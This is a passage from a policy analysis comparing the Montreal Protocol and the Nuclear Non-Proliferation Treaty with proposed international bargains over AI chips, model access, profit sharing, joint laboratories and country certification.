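| HFCs, later substitutes | Cut by 85% by 2036 | Cut by 80% by 2045, or 85% by 2047 |

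The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave developing countries a ten-year delay but no fund, and China and India stayed out. They joined after members agreed in London in 1990 to create one. Under *Article 10*, richer members pay "all agreed incremental costs" of the poorer ones, meaning the extra cost of complying, such as refitting a refrigerator factory for a new gas. This money must be in addition to other aid. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of both the richer and the developing countries voting. *Financing environmental policies in the South* calls this equal voting power almost revolutionary in relations between rich and poor countries.

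Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. From 1990, members had to stop importing the chemicals the treaty originally controlled from non-members, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting them to non-members. Non-members could be exempted if they met the same limits and reported their data. According to Brack, who studied these rules, negotiators later disagreed about whether the bans mattered more for attracting members or for stopping production from moving abroad.

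The earlier payoff model shows why a treaty might need both money and trade bans. In that model, a light user that joined and also lost its catch-up growth gave up 5.7% of a year's income for a 5% benefit. A payment of 0.7% would cover the difference, but the country would still do better by staying out and getting the 5% free. To make joining as good as staying out, the other members would have to pay the full 5.7%, which is the principle behind paying all incremental costs. If staying out also meant losing foreign AI worth 5.4%, a payment of 0.3% would be enough. If downloaded models could replace three-fifths of that loss, the payment would have to rise to about 3.5%.

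Both sides largely kept the ozone bargain. The fund had provided over $3 billion by 2014, according to UNEP. Some donors paid late, and UNEP's *Report of the 10th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records a 1998 appeal to them to pay the balance. Under Article 5, a developing country that can't comply because the money or technology didn't arrive can notify the other members, who can't begin proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem.

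Developing countries had ended nearly all their use of CFCs by 2010. Wikipedia's *Montreal Protocol* reports that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Substitutes became widely available over the same period, so it is hard to say how much the protocol's fund for developing countries contributed to this success.

### Peaceful technology in return for restraint

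Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, while the others accepted the restraint and inspections described in the previous section. In return, the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office, commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful uses. Members also promised to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty doesn't specify how much they must exchange or set a deadline for the negotiations.

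Most states that promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons have kept that promise. Besides the five recognised nuclear powers, only India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have them. The first three never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, after obtaining nuclear technology as a member.

Some of the technology that members shared may have weakened the restraint it was meant to encourage. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's aid projects since 1972 and found that states that received help with producing and reprocessing nuclear fuel were more likely to seek weapons. But states that already wanted weapons would have been keener to ask for such help. Jacques Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often have held back developing countries' ability to build weapons.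 *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes the rarity of weapons programmes largely to governments that feared civil programmes would lead to weapons and intervened to prevent it. If so, sharing a dangerous technology is safest when suppliers keep watching how recipients use it.

The nuclear powers have been slower to keep their side of the bargain, and all five still have nuclear weapons. The other members once had some leverage because the treaty required members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, but in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Review conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended in deadlock. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames disputes over single regional issues, most recently Iran, so the deadlocks aren't only a protest about disarmament. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist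 six months on*, finds continuing disagreement over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

Staying outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also became easier in 2008, when the countries that control most nuclear exports exempted India from their restrictions. India could then buy reactors and fuel without giving up its weapons.

### Access to chips and models

Proposals for bargains over AI take four main forms.

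| Proposal | What the leading AI countries would give | What other countries would give | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional access | Chips, computing time or use of models | Safeguards, audits and reports | The supplier, by ending access |
| Shared proceeds | Part of AI profits or taxes | Support for safety rules | Courts, or nobody if the pledge is voluntary |
| Joint research | Money, chips and researchers | Contributions, staff and compliance | The members of the joint body |
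| Certification | Open trade in AI and chips | Laws that meet a common standard | Member states' customs and export officials |

A bargain that could support a safety agreement would have to bind the states that can build frontier models and give light users more than they could get without it. The leading states would also need a reason to keep their promises once they no longer needed other countries' consent.

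*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes how access to AI could depend on following safety rules, much as nuclear aid depended on inspections. Countries that received computing power would accept audits and reporting duties, and cloud companies could check that nobody was using it to train a dangerous model. These conditions would bind only the recipients, so the United States or China could still build any AI system unless a separate commitment limited it.

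Light users may also get much of the benefit without signing anything. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month in early 2025, or about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. If the price of a given level of ability falls threefold a year, the same use would cost about $2 by the end of 2026. A government that can wait two years has little reason to accept inspections in return for a discount.

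Early access for defenders would be a better offer because it isn't for sale. A bank in Nairobi with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview could have spent five months finding and fixing its security weaknesses before an open-weight model had similar abilities. The leading countries would gain too, since cyberattacks spread across borders. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions, despite their rivalry.

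Promises of access are hard to make credible. A company can end access to a model on its own servers overnight, and Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around such access could end up more vulnerable than before. Nobody can recall installed chips or downloaded weights, but this also makes them the hardest to control if the recipient misuses them. Chips in the recipient's own data centre, open to inspectors, may be the best compromise. At 2025 prices, the $3 billion that the ozone fund had provided by 2014 would buy just under 100,000 H100 chips, so a useful AI fund would have to be much larger.

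### Profits and joint laboratories

Another possibility is to share the profits from AI. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to give away part of any extremely large future profits. Suppose a company pledged a fifth of its annual profits above 1% of world output, which is about $1.2 trillion. If it made a profit of $1.5 trillion in a year, it would owe $60 billion, about $9 for each person in low- and middle-income countries.

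Companies and governments both have a poor record of keeping promises to share their wealth. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to a non-profit, but it dropped the cap in a 2025 restructuring. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Sharing the money with everyone would also give governments no reason to sign a safety agreement. Reserving it for countries that sign would give them one, but people in countries whose governments refused would get nothing.

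Sharing money between the two leading countries could do more for safety. In the race model of Roussel and colleagues, when the loser got 30% of the prize, a catastrophe had to be only half as severe to make a mutual pause stable. But no court could force the winner to pay. Dennis and colleagues note that sharing the technology itself could even intensify the race by bringing the trailing country close enough to win.

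Joint research might make the exchange harder to reverse. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety project that would publish its safety findings and license its commercially valuable inventions cheaply to members. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a larger version, a "CERN for AI" named after Europe's shared particle physics laboratory, which would train frontier models and give businesses in member countries access to them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats such laboratories as an incentive for states to sign an agreement.

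A joint laboratory would bind the leading states only if it replaced their companies' frontier work; otherwise it would add another team to the race. Replacing that work would be very expensive. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026, while CERN's annual budget is about $1.5 billion. A laboratory devoted to safety research would cost far less, but countries could read its published findings without joining. A joint frontier laboratory would be a more lasting bargain, because a government that co-owned the model's weights would be harder to cut off than a customer.

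### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country would have to regulate AI to a common minimum standard. For example, it might require a licence for any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Governments without enough specialists could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips.

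The proposal borrows from the rules for aviation, shipping and money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Trager and colleagues would go further and make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often avoid punishing a violator because each hopes that another will take on the burden. Under the proposal, punishment would be the default, and governments would have to agree to stop it.

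Tying market access to certification makes membership stable until an important market leaves. Suppose complying costs a country 4% of a year's income, and free trade in AI with the whole world is worth 10%. If members make up 60% of the world market, certification is worth 6% and the country stays. If a member with 25% of the world market leaves, certification is worth only 3.5% and the country leaves too. Each departure gives the remaining members less reason to stay.

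Certification gives light users more than they would get by staying out, as long as China or another supplier doesn't offer them the same goods without conditions. It would do less to bind the strongest AI builders. Malaysia would be badly hurt if it lost access to American chips, but the United States would lose little if Malaysia refused American AI. The European Union is large enough to threaten American companies with exclusion, but carrying out the threat would mean losing the use of their models. The proposal also leaves out military AI.

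Customs officials would struggle to apply the import rule, because a shirt from a factory that plans its production with an uncertified model looks like any other shirt. The Montreal Protocol's members faced a similar problem with goods made using the banned chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, and concluded that restricting these imports wasn't feasible. If China were uncertified, even Airbnb's customer service would break the rule, since it relies partly on Alibaba's models.

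Governments also lack a common standard to certify against. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all the governments it studied regulate the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 that define general-purpose AI, only the European Union and South Korea also set a numerical threshold. Any threshold would have to fall every year, as a cap on training would.

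### Where the comparisons fail

Restricting the dangers of general-purpose AI models usually means giving up some of the benefits, because the same model provides both. By contrast, manufacturers could replace the dangerous CFCs in refrigerators and keep nearly all the benefit. Peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are harder to separate, but inspectors can still tell fuel for a typical power station, with 3% to 5% uranium-235, from weapons material at about 90%.

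Cheating on the ozone treaty can also be detected by sampling the air, whereas a secret AI training run cannot. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, and others later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues observe that the nuclear powers shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. The United States and China both want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but each also wants to beat the other.

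The Montreal Protocol's threshold for use per person would be a poor way to assign duties for frontier AI. China qualified as a developing country under that treaty and still uses less AI per person than the United States, yet it builds some of the strongest models. A cap on training would have to apply in every country where someone could exceed it, even if few people there use AI. Use per person is a better guide to duties such as reporting incidents, which matter more as more people use AI.

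A ten-year delay would also be far too long for a cap on training. If training costs fall threefold each year, an ability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1,700 in ten years. By the time the last countries had to comply, the cap would no longer limit who could train it. A delay could still work for duties on use, but the gap between light and heavy users may not last ten years. On the earlier projection, between half and three-fifths of working-age people in the Global South will use AI by 2035, compared with about 29% in the North now. A country's reporting duties might work better if they began when an agreed share of its working-age people used AI, such as 30%, rather than on a fixed date.

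Negotiations also take time. According to the OECD, scientists suggested in 1974 that CFCs might destroy ozone, governments opened a framework convention for signature in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989. That process took 15 years, and the systems that an AI treaty would regulate in 2026 did not exist in 2011.

### Starting small or with everybody

Neither older treaty began with universal membership. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every UN member has since joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it, but France and China joined only in 1992. A cap on AI training couldn't go 22 years without one of the main AI developers. Its founding text could name the United States, China and the main chip-making countries and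 require all of them to ratify before the cap took effect.

An agreement open to every country from the start would have more legitimacy, and light users would help to write it. But Chatham House warns that the UN's need for consensus can reduce talks to the weakest terms every country will accept. The Delhi declaration, signed by 90 countries, imposed no duties, which suggests the same problem. McBride and Thierer object that broad agreements also give authoritarian governments an opportunity to weaken international norms.

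Trager and colleagues would have a small group of governments start early while wider talks continue. Other governments would then have a reason to compromise, since blocking the wider talks wouldn't stop the small group. In 2023 they suggested that governments could agree on the structure of a certification regime within six months of a summit, but three years after the Bletchley summit, no such regime exists. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse than cooperating. A draft already worked out by the leading states would then be very useful, because there would be little time to negotiate with 193 governments.

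Countries that join later have to accept rules they didn't write. The Montreal Protocol's founders made this easier in 1990 by adding a fund to help developing countries comply and giving those countries equal voting power over it. The founders of an AI agreement could offer such terms from the beginning, along with early access to defensive tools.

The leading AI countries would be more likely to keep these promises if they still needed the other members. They need little help now with a cap on the largest training runs, since the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI machines. They will need more help as costs fall and data centres spread, because more countries will be able to reproduce older dangerous abilities or host people who want to. Light users could therefore have more bargaining power in five years than they do today. They could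 use it at each renewal if the agreement expired every five years unless most of the leading AI countries and most of the other members voted to renew it. The non-nuclear states gave up this kind of leverage in 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was extended indefinitely.
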